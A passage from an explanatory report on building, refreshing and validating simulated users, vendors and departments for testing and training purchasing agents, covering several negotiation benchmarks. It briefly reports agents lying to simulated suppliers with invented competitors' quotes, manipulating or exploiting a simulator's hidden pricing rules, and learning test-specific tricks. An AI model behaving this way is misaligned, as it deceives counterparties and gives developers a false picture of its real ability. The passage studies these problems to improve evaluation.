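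They also found that models exaggerate written instructions about behaviour, some more than others. Some τ-bench customers have instructions such as "You are extremely distraught". Llama 3 70B responded with stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o just wrote that it was really upset. With such instructions, GPT-5-mini's average message grew from 514 to 1,218 characters. A persona that calls a finance officer "strict" could therefore produce a brief refusal from one model and a lecture from the model that replaces it. Real examples should help because they show how strongly to express a trait.

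Removing the behavioural instructions raised the average success rate of a GPT-4.1 agent on retail tasks from 61.4% to 68.4% across six simulators. Adding the real profiles then lowered it to 64.9%. Zhu and colleagues call this a realistic stress test, but no people did the tasks in their study, so nobody knows which figure is closest to the agent's success rate with real customers. Some of the difficulty is probably artificial. In one airline task, a simulated customer with a terse profile didn't say which two bookings to cancel, and the agent cancelled four. A real customer might be just as terse, but would have a reason to mention the bookings they wanted to keep.

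The profiles also describe the wrong people for many purposes. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) notes that drawing profiles at random from WildChat makes a simulator behave like an outside group rather than the users it is supposed to represent. WildChat's users are mostly young and often talk about entertainment or technology, so their typing habits are a doubtful guide to how a wholesaler's sales team writes.

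Fine-tuning can capture habits that are hard to describe in instructions. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained the UserLM models to write the user's side of 343,951 WildChat conversations. Each model receives the conversation so far and a brief summary of what the user wants, then predicts the user's next message or the end of the conversation. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each word or piece of a word. On messages from people who weren't in the training data, the larger UserLM had a perplexity of 4.3, compared with 16.1 for the best of the other models. On a separate collection of conversations, the figures were 7.4 and 20.8.

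Training a user simulator from a model that had only learned to predict text worked better than training it from an assistant model, in line with Binz and colleagues' results. When GPT-4o helped simulated users with coding and maths problems, it succeeded 74.6% of the time if GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% if UserLM did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic. They may be right, but they didn't have people work through the same problems for comparison. A simulator can also make an agent fail by handling the simulator's own instructions badly, as Zhou and colleagues found with other fine-tuned models.

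UserLM is also slower to update than a set of profiles. Training the larger version took 227 hours on four graphics processors, whereas a developer can replace a profile in minutes. Its creators split WildChat by person rather than by date, so their test doesn't show how well the model predicts people a year later. Suh and colleagues did test a simulator on later data (see a later section).

Developers can check in advance whether a simulator might cope with change. Google Research's *ConvApparel* uses conversations between people and two shopping agents, one deliberately bad. Developers train a simulator only on conversations with the good agent, then have it talk to the bad one. If the simulator is faithful, its responses should show more frustration and less satisfaction, as people's did. Developers could test a simulated vendor in a similar way, using a buying agent that behaves unlike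 any in the vendor's records, but passing would not show that the vendor's prices were current.

### A refresh cycle for the finance department

Suppose the finance department announces that from 1 September it will accept only quotes less than 30 days old. The developer of the simulated department needs to find out what this changes and update the simulation. The numbers in this example are invented.

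The developer starts by collecting recent requests, along with the attached documents, the department's replies and its decisions. The documents are essential because a reply such as "please resubmit" is uninformative without the attached quote that prompted it. The collection will still be incomplete. If an officer tells a colleague in the corridor not to bother applying, no request or refusal is recorded, so the records may make the department look more generous than it is.

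Next, the developer holds back 100 requests from before the change and the latest 100 from after it, and uses only the others to update the simulation. Each request has to stay with all its replies, or part of an exchange used for the update may also appear in the test. Naous and colleagues also kept all of a person's conversations on the same side of the split, which is impractical for a department with three officers. Splitting by date is a good alternative, because it tests whether the simulation can predict later decisions.

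The developer then gives the held-back requests to the simulated department and compares its decisions with the real ones.

| Held-back requests (invented figures) | Real department approves | Old simulation approves | Updated simulation approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from before 1 September | 70% | 68% | 68% |
| 100 from after 1 September | 40% | 70% | 43% |

A useful measure of staleness is how far the gap between the simulated and real approval rates has grown:

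staleness = (simulated rate − real rate, after) − (simulated rate − real rate, before)

For the old simulation this is (70 − 40) − (68 − 70), or 32 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap matters because a simulation that was always 30 points too lenient would have low fidelity but wouldn't be stale. Using the same requests for both departments also matters because, if staff learned to attach newer quotes, the real approval rate would recover without any change in the department's strictness.

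The measure's precision depends on how often the two departments disagree. Suppose they disagree on 6 of the earlier requests and 32 of the later ones. The margin of error is then about 11 points, so the 32-point change is clearly real. With only 20 requests from each period and the same rates of disagreement, the margin would be about 24 points, and the developer would miss most policy changes. A small company may therefore be better off reading each disagreement than relying on the rate. Reading them is worthwhile in any case, because 20 wrong approvals and 20 wrong refusals would leave the overall rate unchanged.

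Simulators can be compared with people on more than their decisions. *UXBench Pro* has a simulator take over a real conversation at an early, middle or late point and compares what it does next with what the person did, scoring reactions, content and style separately. Liu and colleagues simulate whole conversations about the same tasks and compare the overall patterns. The first method would suit checking the finance department's individual replies, while the second would show whether it asks for documents all at once or one at a time.

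To update the simulation, the developer adds the 30-day rule to the code with its starting date, so that requests from August still fall under the old policy. If the replies show that officers now just send a link to the policy, the developer also changes the persona and adds a real example. A department may need more than one persona. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that combining simulators with complementary behaviour matched real users better than using either alone, so a mixture of a helpful officer and a curt one may represent the department better than an average of the two.

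In this example, the updated simulation approves 43% of the later requests, and the staleness measure falls to 5 points. The remaining 5 points could be due to chance. The developer shouldn't keep adjusting the simulation until the measure reaches zero, because that would in effect turn the held-back requests into training data. The next cycle needs a new set of held-back requests.

The developer then records the rules, the personas, the exact language model, its settings and the date as a new version. AutoBuddy does this strictly, tying each document that a task mentions to an exact revision and stopping the build of the simulated company if any is missing.

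Finally, the developer reruns the old tests. An order for $9,800 should go through as before, while one for $19,600 with a 45-day-old quote should now be returned. If the agent fails a test whose expected result shouldn't have changed, the update may have broken something. Hu and colleagues likewise recommend checking that tasks are still solvable after changing the model that runs a simulation.

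Experiments support parts of this cycle, including holding back data, comparing simulated replies with real ones and adding real examples. But there seems to be no published test of how often to refresh a simulated vendor or department, or of whether agents trained on a regularly refreshed one do better with real people. For now, it makes sense to run the whole cycle whenever a policy is known to have changed or the language model is replaced, and to compare a small sample of decisions every month to look for unreported changes.

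Event logs could reduce the work of the monthly check. Purchasing software usually records when someone submits a request, when the department asks for a document and when it decides. Process mining uses such logs to reconstruct how a procedure really works, which may differ from the written policy. Process mining researchers have also developed and tested ways to detect when a procedure changed. A log might show, for example, that the department takes six days to answer although the limit in the policy is two, and the developer could give the simulated department the same delay. Logs don't usually contain the reasons for decisions or the wording of messages, so the developer would still need the correspondence.

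Some companies build a "digital twin" of an organisation, a model they keep updating from its live data. Connecting one to personas played by language models is attractive but so far only a proposal. Automatic updates would also copy the organisation's mistakes. If officers wrongly approved split orders for a month, the simulated department would start approving them too.

### Current simulators and comparable scores

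Every update should make the simulated departments more accurate, but it also means that last year's agent and this year's have faced different versions of them. Running both agents with both versions would allow a fair comparison.

Replacing the simulator can change agents' scores by different amounts, so retesting one old agent and adjusting all the other scores by the same amount isn't enough. When Hu and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with Qwen 3.5 Plus as the simulator in *OCCUBENCH*, Kimi K2.5's score fell by 11.7 points while GLM-5's rose by 1.5. Rankings were more stable than scores, with the same agent ahead under both simulators in 24 of 28 pairs.

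A developer can keep a frozen version of the personas for measuring progress and a current one for deciding whether to deploy an agent. The frozen version shouldn't influence deployment, since an agent could keep improving at satisfying rules that the company abandoned a year ago. Freezing the personas requires a language model that the developer can store, which favours models with downloadable weights. A department whose decisions are governed by rules needs the stored model only to word its replies.

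### Privacy limits on real correspondence

The best evidence of how a department behaves is its email, which its staff wrote for other reasons. The largest known sale of such data for AI was of Spirit Airlines' internal records. The airline stopped operating in May 2026, and Google won the bankruptcy auction for the records in August (Bomey, 2026, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*). The flight attendants' union and 121 members of Congress objected. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a judge approved the sale in November, after Google agreed to leave out medical, drug-testing, disciplinary and identity records. Google must also remove identifying details, let an independent assessor check the result, and not try to identify anyone.

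Google wants the data for training AI models in general. As a basis for a simulated company, it would have two further limitations. A closed company's archive can't be refreshed, and Zeng and colleagues point out that any archive contains only the decisions people made. If the finance department never received a request with a 45-day-old quote, its email won't show how it would have responded. A simulator such as MiniCorp can replay the same week with a different decision, but the replay shows only what the simulator would do. Finding out whether a real department would do the same still requires real records.

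Removing identifying details is harder for a small department than for an airline. If only one officer writes "as I said on Tuesday", everyone in the company can identify that officer from a persona that copies the phrase. Leaving out the quotations would protect people better but would probably make the personas less realistic. In Zhu and colleagues' test, people with only one conversation had no examples left. In travel, 41% of people had only one conversation, and writing style matched in 17% of conversations. In business and finance, 24% of people had only one, and style matched in 30% of conversations. The subjects differ in other ways too, so the missing examples may not explain the whole gap.

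Records of decisions are easier to share than the messages around them. A developer can update the 30-day rule and the approval rates from a table of amounts, document dates and outcomes, without reading anyone's messages. Records of dealings with outside vendors are harder to share, because they contain messages from sales representatives who never agreed to their use in training, and often prices that the wholesaler gave the buyer in confidence.

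## Business benchmarks: suppliers played by a model and suppliers governed by rules

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) keeps a simulated supplier's facts current by looking them up on the web whenever the supplier has to reply. In this test, an agent runs a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices.

To buy stock, the agent searches the web for wholesalers near its address and emails them, but the emails never reach the real firms. Overnight, for each email addressed to a real wholesaler, the program looks up the firm with the search service Perplexity and has GPT-4o write the reply. If the agent asks what the firm sells, the reply lists products that the search found. To order, the agent must specify the items, quantities, delivery address and an account number. The goods arrive a few days later.

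Live web searches keep the suppliers' product ranges up to date without anyone maintaining them. But a wholesaler's website doesn't list the lowest price the wholesaler would accept, so GPT-4o has to make one up and may produce a different figure next time. Because the searches are live, two agents tested six months apart may also deal with suppliers who offer different products.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. The agent caused at least some of this variation. In one run it believed that its orders had arrived when they hadn't, failed to stock the machine and eventually tried to contact the FBI. But because a model played the suppliers, nobody can say how much of the remaining variation came from the agent and how much from suppliers who happened to be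 generous or difficult.

### Persuadable suppliers

The sequel simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by the research group Epoch AI. Language models still play the suppliers. Andon Labs, which made both versions, says that a perfect strategy would include negotiating these suppliers' prices down to zero. The company estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI. An agent that got its stock for nothing might earn more, but the extra money would mostly reflect its skill at manipulating language models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that agents also lie to these suppliers, for example by inventing competitors' quotes, which a later section discusses.

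How easily a current model gives up its minimum price is less clear. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a bargaining test called TERMS-Bench. Each of the 13 models tested had a reservation price and played the seller in half of its 1,800 negotiations. Seven models never broke a critical rule, such as the ban on accepting a price worse than their limit, and the worst model did so in 2.06% of negotiations. Recent models can therefore keep to a limit in ordinary haggling. But they faced a coded opponent that didn't try to talk them out of their limit, so the result doesn't show how they would cope with an agent that had learned to do that.

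A developer could let a model do the bargaining and have code block any sale below the minimum, so the chair vendor would never sell below $90. But if the agent could always talk the vendor down to exactly $90, it would still capture the whole $20 between the two reservation prices. To prevent this, the code has to control how the vendor concedes as well as its minimum price.

### How a coded supplier bargains

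In TERMS-Bench, code draws the counterparty's hidden reservation price, urgency and stance at the start of each negotiation. A deal is possible in two thirds of the negotiations, and in half of those the counterparty tends to be in more of a hurry. In the remaining third, no price suits both sides, so the right result is no deal.

Zhang and colleagues also vary how the counterparty behaves. Four of their six behaviour types combine how strongly the counterparty reacts to the agent's recent offers with whether its tone reveals its stance. The fifth has erratic prices and an unreliable tone, and the sixth bargains hard and pressures the agent.

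Fan and colleagues adapt these rules for the suppliers in E-Commerce Bench and calibrate prices on data from the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. They also keep each product's price floor the same all year.

| | Vending-Bench | Vending-Bench 2 | TERMS-Bench | E-Commerce Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the supplier's price | Language model | Language model | Code | Code |
| Hidden minimum price in the code | No | No | New for each negotiation | Fixed for each product |
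| Same decisions if the agent repeats its actions | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dishonest suppliers | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Fan and colleagues use the item from Ridge Express as an example. The opening quote is ¥149.81, the agent can expect to resell the item for about ¥199.75, and the hidden floor is ¥101.27. The two sides therefore have ¥98.48 to divide. If the agent accepts the opening quote, it gets ¥49.94, or 51%. If it negotiates the price down to ¥110, it gets 91%.

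A supplier with the temperament that the benchmark calls "candid", an urgency of 0.65 and a neutral stance gives up about 30% of the remaining distance to its floor price each round, so its concessions shrink as it approaches the floor. If the buyer keeps its offer unchanged, the price falls from ¥149.81 to about ¥135, then ¥125, then ¥118, apart from some random variation.

The toughest honest suppliers start by conceding only 16% of the distance, and they react much more strongly to a buyer who gives way. If the buyer keeps raising its offer by ¥14 or more per round, they stop conceding, apart from random variation, while a candid supplier would still concede 27%.

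Before it makes a counter-offer, the code decides at random whether to accept the buyer's latest offer. For a candid supplier, the chance is approximately

σ(6m + u − 2(1 − √(k/10)))

Here m is how far the offer is above the floor, as a share of this item's ¥224.72 price range, u is urgency, and k is the round number. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The full formula has two more terms for the buyer's recent behaviour, but they make almost no difference with this type of supplier.

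| Buyer's offer | Chance of acceptance in round 1 | Chance of acceptance in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ¥101 (below the floor) | 0% | 0% |
| ¥102 | 33% | 44% |
| ¥125 | 48% | 59% |
| ¥149.81 | 64% | 74% |

When the code makes a counter-offer, a language model writes the message that states the price. Any sale has to match the code's quote, so the message's tone or mistakes don't change what the agent pays.

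One conversation shows how separate the two layers are. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to buy 50 more of the item, which it had last bought for ¥103.11. It offered ¥102, then ¥103.11, then ¥110, and mentioned its earlier price, its regular orders and immediate payment. The supplier's messages praised their ongoing partnership while its price fell from ¥131.44 to ¥118.92 and then to ¥116.74, which the agent accepted. The formulas don't include earlier prices, regular orders or prompt payment, so those arguments had no effect.

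### What the coded suppliers showed about agents

Because Zhang and colleagues know the counterparty's limit, they can measure how much of the available gain each agent captured. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal, a common measure of success, did little to distinguish the models. Where a deal was possible, 12 of the 13 models made one at least 95% of the time. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro did so 99.9% of the time and captured 52% of the gain, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so 99.3% of the time and captured 69%. A simple program that gave up 30% of its remaining bargaining room with every offer matched Doubao's deal rate but captured only 39%.

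The counterparty's wording also affected the agents, even though it couldn't affect the price. When Zhang and colleagues removed the messages and showed only the prices, Claude Opus 4.6's share of the gain in completed deals rose from 68% to 72%, and Grok 4.20's rose from 60% to 64%. The agents seem to have conceded too much to a friendly tone and reacted badly to a threatening one. This weakness could be harder to detect with a model-played supplier, whose friendly tone might come with a better price.

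E-Commerce Bench tests whether an agent can use such skills for a year. Fan and colleagues gave 18 models ¥100,000 each. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ending with an average of ¥1,431,425, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. The benchmark has 576 suppliers, 152 of them dishonest, and Sol spent 18.5% of its purchasing budget with the dishonest ones. Claude Opus 4.7 spent 0.12% with them and bargained best, but it ended with about ¥259,000.

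The dishonest suppliers use five scams. One kind of supplier sells a worthless membership for ¥1,000, another promises a discount on the next order but never gives it, and a third invents a deadline. These three kinds also have price floors that are on average 22% higher than those of honest suppliers. The other two kinds agree on a fair price, then either deliver only 60% to 70% of the goods or send defective ones that customers return.

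An agent can make a large profit despite these scams because the inflated prices are still within the range an honest supplier might charge, and short deliveries still contain most of the goods. With more expensive frauds, Sol might not have come first. Its exact rank for avoiding fraud is also uncertain, because for 15 of the 18 models, the share of spending that went to dishonest suppliers had a standard deviation across the five runs that was larger than its average.

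The main score also varied widely between runs. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its five runs, and its average of ¥702,000 had a standard deviation of ¥616,000. Qwen3.7-Max ended one year with ¥6,290 and another with ¥358,790. Fixed rules make these runs comparable because results can differ only if the agent acts differently or the suppliers' wording or advertised delivery times vary. But the rules don't make the agent more consistent, so a developer still needs many runs to tell two agents apart.

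### An agent can learn the rule

Fixed rules stop an agent from talking a supplier below its floor, but the agent can learn the rules instead. In all 60 product categories, Fan and colleagues set the average opening quote halfway between the floor and the reference price, which the agent can see. An agent that discovered this could estimate an honest supplier's floor:

floor ≈ 2 × opening quote − reference price

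For the Ridge Express item, this gives 2 × 149.81 − 199.75 = ¥99.87, which is ¥1.40 below the true floor. Individual quotes for this item vary by about ¥4.50, so an estimate from one quote would typically be off by about ¥9. The agent could improve the estimate by averaging several quotes. It could also use what it learned from other products in the same category, where the floor is the same fraction of the reference price.

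The agent could then keep offering ¥102. Under the acceptance formula, a candid supplier will agree within three rounds about 77% of the time, and the agent then gets 99% of the amount to be divided. The supplier can't walk away, because its code allows that only when an offer is below the floor. Repeating an offer works less well with the toughest suppliers, whose code penalises a buyer that barely moves, but they can't leave either. A human sales representative who received the same very low offer three times might well stop replying.

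None of the 18 models came close to this. With honest suppliers, they captured between 60% and 81% of the amount to be divided, whereas accepting every opening quote would have given them 50%. Most also failed to learn from experience within the year. On repeat orders from the same supplier, 16 of the 18 paid more, relative to the best price they had already won, than they would have if their own prices had come in random order. But each run gave an agent only one simulated year. An agent trained by reinforcement learning could go through thousands, with the same 576 suppliers each time, and might memorise the 152 names to avoid.

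Zhang and colleagues tested a milder form of learning. They gave GPT-5 three simple bargaining tips and used a program to improve the tips over 72 practice negotiations. Claude Opus 4.6 read each batch of negotiations and suggested better tips. On 1,800 new negotiations with the same kinds of counterparty, the average score rose from 0.674 to 0.776. This closed 38% of the gap to a strategy that knew the counterparty's hidden details.

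Some of the resulting advice would help in any negotiation, such as conceding in small, shrinking steps. Other parts are useful only in the test, such as the reminder that "correctly identifying a no-deal scenario scores 1.0" and the warning that many negotiations end within one or two rounds. Zhang and colleagues didn't try the advice on people, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better bargaining and how much from better knowledge of the simulator.

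With the counterparty's messages switched off, giving GPT-5 the counterparty's formulas raised the share of the gain it captured only from 56% to 61%. Also revealing the counterparty's behaviour type, urgency and stance raised it to 64%, and revealing the reservation price raised it to 97%. A model given the rules therefore doesn't automatically exploit them. Training might have a larger effect, because it rewards whatever works, even if the agent never understands why.

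A developer can make the rules harder to learn by changing them between runs. TERMS-Bench already draws a new reservation price for each negotiation and has six behaviour types. For training, the developer could also vary the relation between quote and floor, rename the suppliers and hold back some behaviour types for the final test. This would stop the agent from memorising one set of numbers, but it wouldn't help if all the versions left out the same things.

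### Realistic prices and unrealistic bargaining

The most important omissions are reasons for a supplier to lower its price. The formulas don't include competitors' prices or the size of the order, so a buyer of 200 chairs would get the same price per chair as a buyer of one. In the earlier invented example, showing competing quotes saved 8% with real vendors. The coded suppliers can't be swayed by false arguments because they ignore all arguments, including true ones, so showing them competing quotes would save nothing. An agent that trained with them would learn not to show quotes.

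Shopping around is also less useful in E-Commerce Bench than in reality, because every honest supplier of a product has the same price floor. Real wholesalers have different costs, and one with a full warehouse may accept much less than its rivals. Each supplier in the benchmark follows one of a few behaviour templates, and two honest suppliers with the same template bargain identically apart from random variation.

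An agent trained on these suppliers could learn to avoid honest ones that concede slowly. In the benchmark, suppliers who cheat during the negotiation lower their price by only 0.8% to 1.7% of the reference price per counter-offer, while the different types of honest supplier lower theirs by 3.9% to 9.9%. Slow concessions are therefore a good sign of fraud in the benchmark, but in a real market an honest wholesaler with a thin profit margin might also refuse to lower its price.

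Zhang and colleagues replaced their invented prices with price histories for 831 products sold on Amazon and retested 11 models. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on the invented prices. But the same code made the counterparty's decisions in both versions, so the result can't show whether the ranking would hold with human sellers. Zhang and colleagues say they didn't estimate their counterparty from human behaviour, and they leave studies with people for later.

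The rules have some basis in research on people. For example, Fan and colleagues cite evidence that buyers who concede quickly do worse. But an agent's best strategy depends on the size of an effect as well as its direction. If a real vendor concedes 10% of the remaining distance to its floor price each round instead of 30%, an agent that has learned to expect a good price by the fourth message will give up too early or pay too much. A company could estimate the size from the sequence of offers in its own negotiation records, but it would have to infer the floor because it would see only the vendor's prices.

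For the chair purchase, a coded vendor is probably the better choice for testing whether an agent keeps to its budget, notices when no deal is possible and isn't swayed by friendly wording. It is a poor test of whether the agent argues well. A developer could add rules for some arguments, such as a discount for orders over 100 chairs or a response to a competitor's written quote, but each rule makes the vendor more realistic only if the developer knows how real vendors respond.

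### When models bargain with each other

If a language model plays the seller as well as the buyer, the seller can respond to any argument, but it may agree too readily. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer had information about demand for the product, and the two negotiated a quantity and a payment. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time.

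The study compares the models with an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each side does as well as it can given what it knows and the other side's strategy. Besides the agreement rate, it examines whether the agents create value, divide it predictably and avoid contracts that lose money.

Near-universal agreement isn't a fault in itself, because refusing a deal that would benefit both sides wastes money. But people sometimes fail to reach such deals, and Zhang and colleagues cite research that attributes some of these failures to each side overestimating the strength of its position. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares the models with theory, not with human buyers and sellers, so it can't show how far 98.9% is from the human rate in the same task.

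A high agreement rate would matter most in training. If a simulated wholesaler never ends the conversation, the agent can make one more demand at no risk, and it will learn to do so every time. A real wholesaler might sell the chairs to someone else. The agent would also get almost no practice in deciding when to stop negotiating, find another supplier or ask the budget holder for more money.

Coded suppliers have the same problem. Fan and colleagues recorded 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers, and only 73 ended without a deal. The agent refused in 72 of those, and the supplier walked away in one. These figures leave out negotiations the agent abandoned halfway. Even so, an agent in E-Commerce Bench runs little risk of losing an honest supplier by bargaining too hard. TERMS-Bench offers more practice in walking away, because a third of its negotiations have no acceptable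 price. But its counterparty can't walk away from an offer it could profitably accept.

Language models aren't agreeable in every set-up. In experiments described earlier, GPT-5.4 rarely reached a deal with an unyielding seller, and Luca and colleagues' angry buyers almost never reached one. So a developer can get nearly any agreement rate by changing the persona or the task. The 98.9% agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that models are agreeable by nature, and a lower rate wouldn't show that a simulated vendor is realistic.

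An agent can also reach a deal that is bad for its user. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone. The buyer's agent negotiated the price down from about $1,000 to $900 and bought the phone, $400 over budget. The article also reports that weaker seller agents made up to 14% less profit than in negotiations between equally capable agents. Replacing the model that plays a simulated vendor could therefore change how good a buying agent looks, even if both models agree to every deal.

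Checking when the simulated vendor refuses would be a better test than measuring the overall agreement rate. Suppose the company will pay at most $110 per chair. If the vendor's minimum is $90, there is $20 to divide and most negotiations should succeed. If the minimum is $108, there is only $2 to divide, and real negotiators would probably fail more often because neither side can tell that a deal is possible. A developer could run the simulated vendor with both minimums and compare how often talks fail, and after how many rounds, with the company's records of similar purchases. Those records would have to include failed negotiations, which companies may not record as carefully as their orders.

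## Training experiments: do gains carry over to people?

An agent that practises with suppliers simulated by coded formulas may learn those formulas, and one that practises with language models may learn how to persuade the models. To find out whether such habits make an agent perform worse with people, researchers have to train agents with different simulated counterparties and have people judge the results. Suh and colleagues did this for chat assistants.

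They trained several copies of the same assistant, a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and changed only the simulated user that each copy practised with. The starting model, the graders and the training method stayed the same. All the simulated users also ran on one model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so they differed only in how the researchers had turned that model into a user:

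- The basic prompted simulator receives an instruction to play a human user, a goal, and advice such as to avoid giving too much detail. It writes every user message.
- The real-opening simulator has the same instruction, but each conversation begins with a message that a real person sent to a chatbot.
- The persona simulator also begins with a real message, and in most conversations it has to be impatient, type carelessly or ask for things the assistant can't do.
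- The fine-tuned simulator begins with a real message too, but the researchers had trained it on the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

Two language models graded each conversation on how well the assistant met the user's goal and how useful and clear its replies were, and these grades served as the reward. The assistant had five separate conversations from each opening, and training reinforced what the assistant did in the better ones. The simulated user had the same persona in all five, so the assistant didn't lose marks for being assigned an impatient user. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

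### What people preferred

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people through Prolific to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement on a topic of their choice, with the assistants' help. In each of at least five turns, participants saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, picked the better one and continued from it. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

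The researchers also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real chatbot conversations. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and three language models that were not used in training check it against a list of requirements. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

| Simulator used in training | Wins against the untrained assistant, judged by people | Wins against the untrained assistant on WildBench | WildBench requirements met |
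|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | – | 51.1% |
| Basic prompted | 50.6% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Real opening | Not tested | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Personas | Not tested | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 58.1% | 68.4% | 61.5% |

People had no clear preference between the untrained assistant and the one trained with the basic prompted simulator. The margin of error runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, so this training may have helped or hurt slightly. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator had a real but modest advantage, beating the untrained one 58.1% of the time and the one trained with the basic simulator 57.3% of the time.

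Part of the 57.3% may come from the opening messages, which were real for the fine-tuned simulator but made up by the basic one. On WildBench, an assistant trained with the basic simulator and real openings beat one trained with the basic simulator alone 55.2% of the time. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator in turn beat that one 60.0% of the time, so fine-tuning seems to matter even when both simulators start from real messages.

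But WildBench probably exaggerates the benefit, because its requests come from WildChat users, the same group the fine-tuned simulator had learned to imitate. The paid writers were a different group, so their smaller preference is better evidence of whether the gains carry over to new people.

The writing tasks may also have exaggerated the difference between the simulators. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met more requirements than the one trained with the basic simulator, by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but there was no clear difference in maths or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in maths and coding depends mostly on getting the right answer, while a writing assistant has to adjust to what the user wants. If the same holds for purchasing, the choice of simulator should matter more for haggling over the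 chairs than for filling in the finance department's form.

Participants' comments fit this explanation. They often said that the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gave personal replies that took account of what had come before, though some found the replies too long. They liked the complete drafts from the assistant trained with the basic simulator, but often found that it sounded stiff and overused bullet points.

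The experiment was also limited to English and to assistants that were tiny by current standards. Each assistant came from a single training run, so the margins of error account for variation between participants but not between training runs. Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and got the same ranking on WildBench, which makes luck in training unlikely to explain the whole result. Because participants continued from whichever reply they preferred, each assistant was often answering a conversation that its rival had helped to write. The study therefore shows which replies people liked, but not which assistant would have produced the better blog post alone.

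Most importantly for a buying agent, nobody in the study was bargaining. The user and the assistant wanted the same thing, whereas a vendor loses a dollar for every dollar the agent saves. An assistant trained to please a simulated user learns something mildly useful even if that user is unrealistic, but a buyer trained to press a simulated vendor could do worse than an untrained one if real vendors respond by ending the talks.

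### Scores with unfamiliar simulators

Tests with people are expensive, so Suh and colleagues also tried a cheaper check, cross-simulator evaluation. They paired every assistant with every simulator, including a second fine-tuned one that no assistant had trained with. The scores are the graders' marks converted to a 0–100 scale.

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic prompted | Trained with real opening | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned |
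|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The basic-trained assistant scores 88.5 with its own training partner and 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator. The fine-tuned simulator is harder to satisfy because it withholds information and writes ambiguously, so overfitting doesn't explain the whole 15.6-point fall. Even the untrained assistant, which can't have overfitted to either simulator, scores 7.6 points lower with the fine-tuned one. Scores are therefore comparable only within the same row.

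The assistants trained with the basic and fine-tuned simulators score almost the same in the first row, at 88.5 and 88.7, but are 9.6 points apart in the fourth, at 72.9 and 82.5. A developer who tested both assistants only with the basic simulator would conclude that the choice of training simulator made no difference. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scores highest in every row, including the three for prompted simulators it was not trained with.

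The size of a drop in score can also mislead. Bao and colleagues found that 4-billion-parameter agents trained with uninformative users lost less than other agents when they moved from informative users to uninformative ones. They lost less only because they had started lower. A company comparing two buying agents should therefore look at how well each does with the unfamiliar vendor, not at how much its score falls.

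Cross-simulator evaluation ranked Suh and colleagues' assistants sensibly but poorly predicted how much people would value the training. With the fine-tuned simulator, the basic-trained assistant scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, but people couldn't tell which of the two was better. One possible reason is that the same two models supplied the training reward and graded the evaluation, so the assistant may have learned to produce what they score highly as well as what works with the simulator. Changing the simulator doesn't reveal this, so developers should also change the graders or use a score that needs none, such as the price paid.

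Suh and colleagues also compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the one trained with the real-opening simulator, turn by turn. When the real-opening simulator played the user, the gap between their scores stayed about the same throughout the conversation. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the gap widened, because both assistants' scores fell in later turns but those of the assistant trained with the real-opening simulator fell faster.

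The likely reason is that both assistants had practised with real opening messages, so the first turn was familiar to both, but the follow-ups were not. An assistant that has seen only clear, cooperative follow-ups handles a vague one badly, which leads to another unfamiliar message, and the errors build up as the theoretical bound allows. With people, the advantage of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also tended to grow with each turn, although about 90 choices per turn are too few to be sure. A negotiation over 200 chairs could easily run longer than five exchanges, so a five-turn test may understate the problem.

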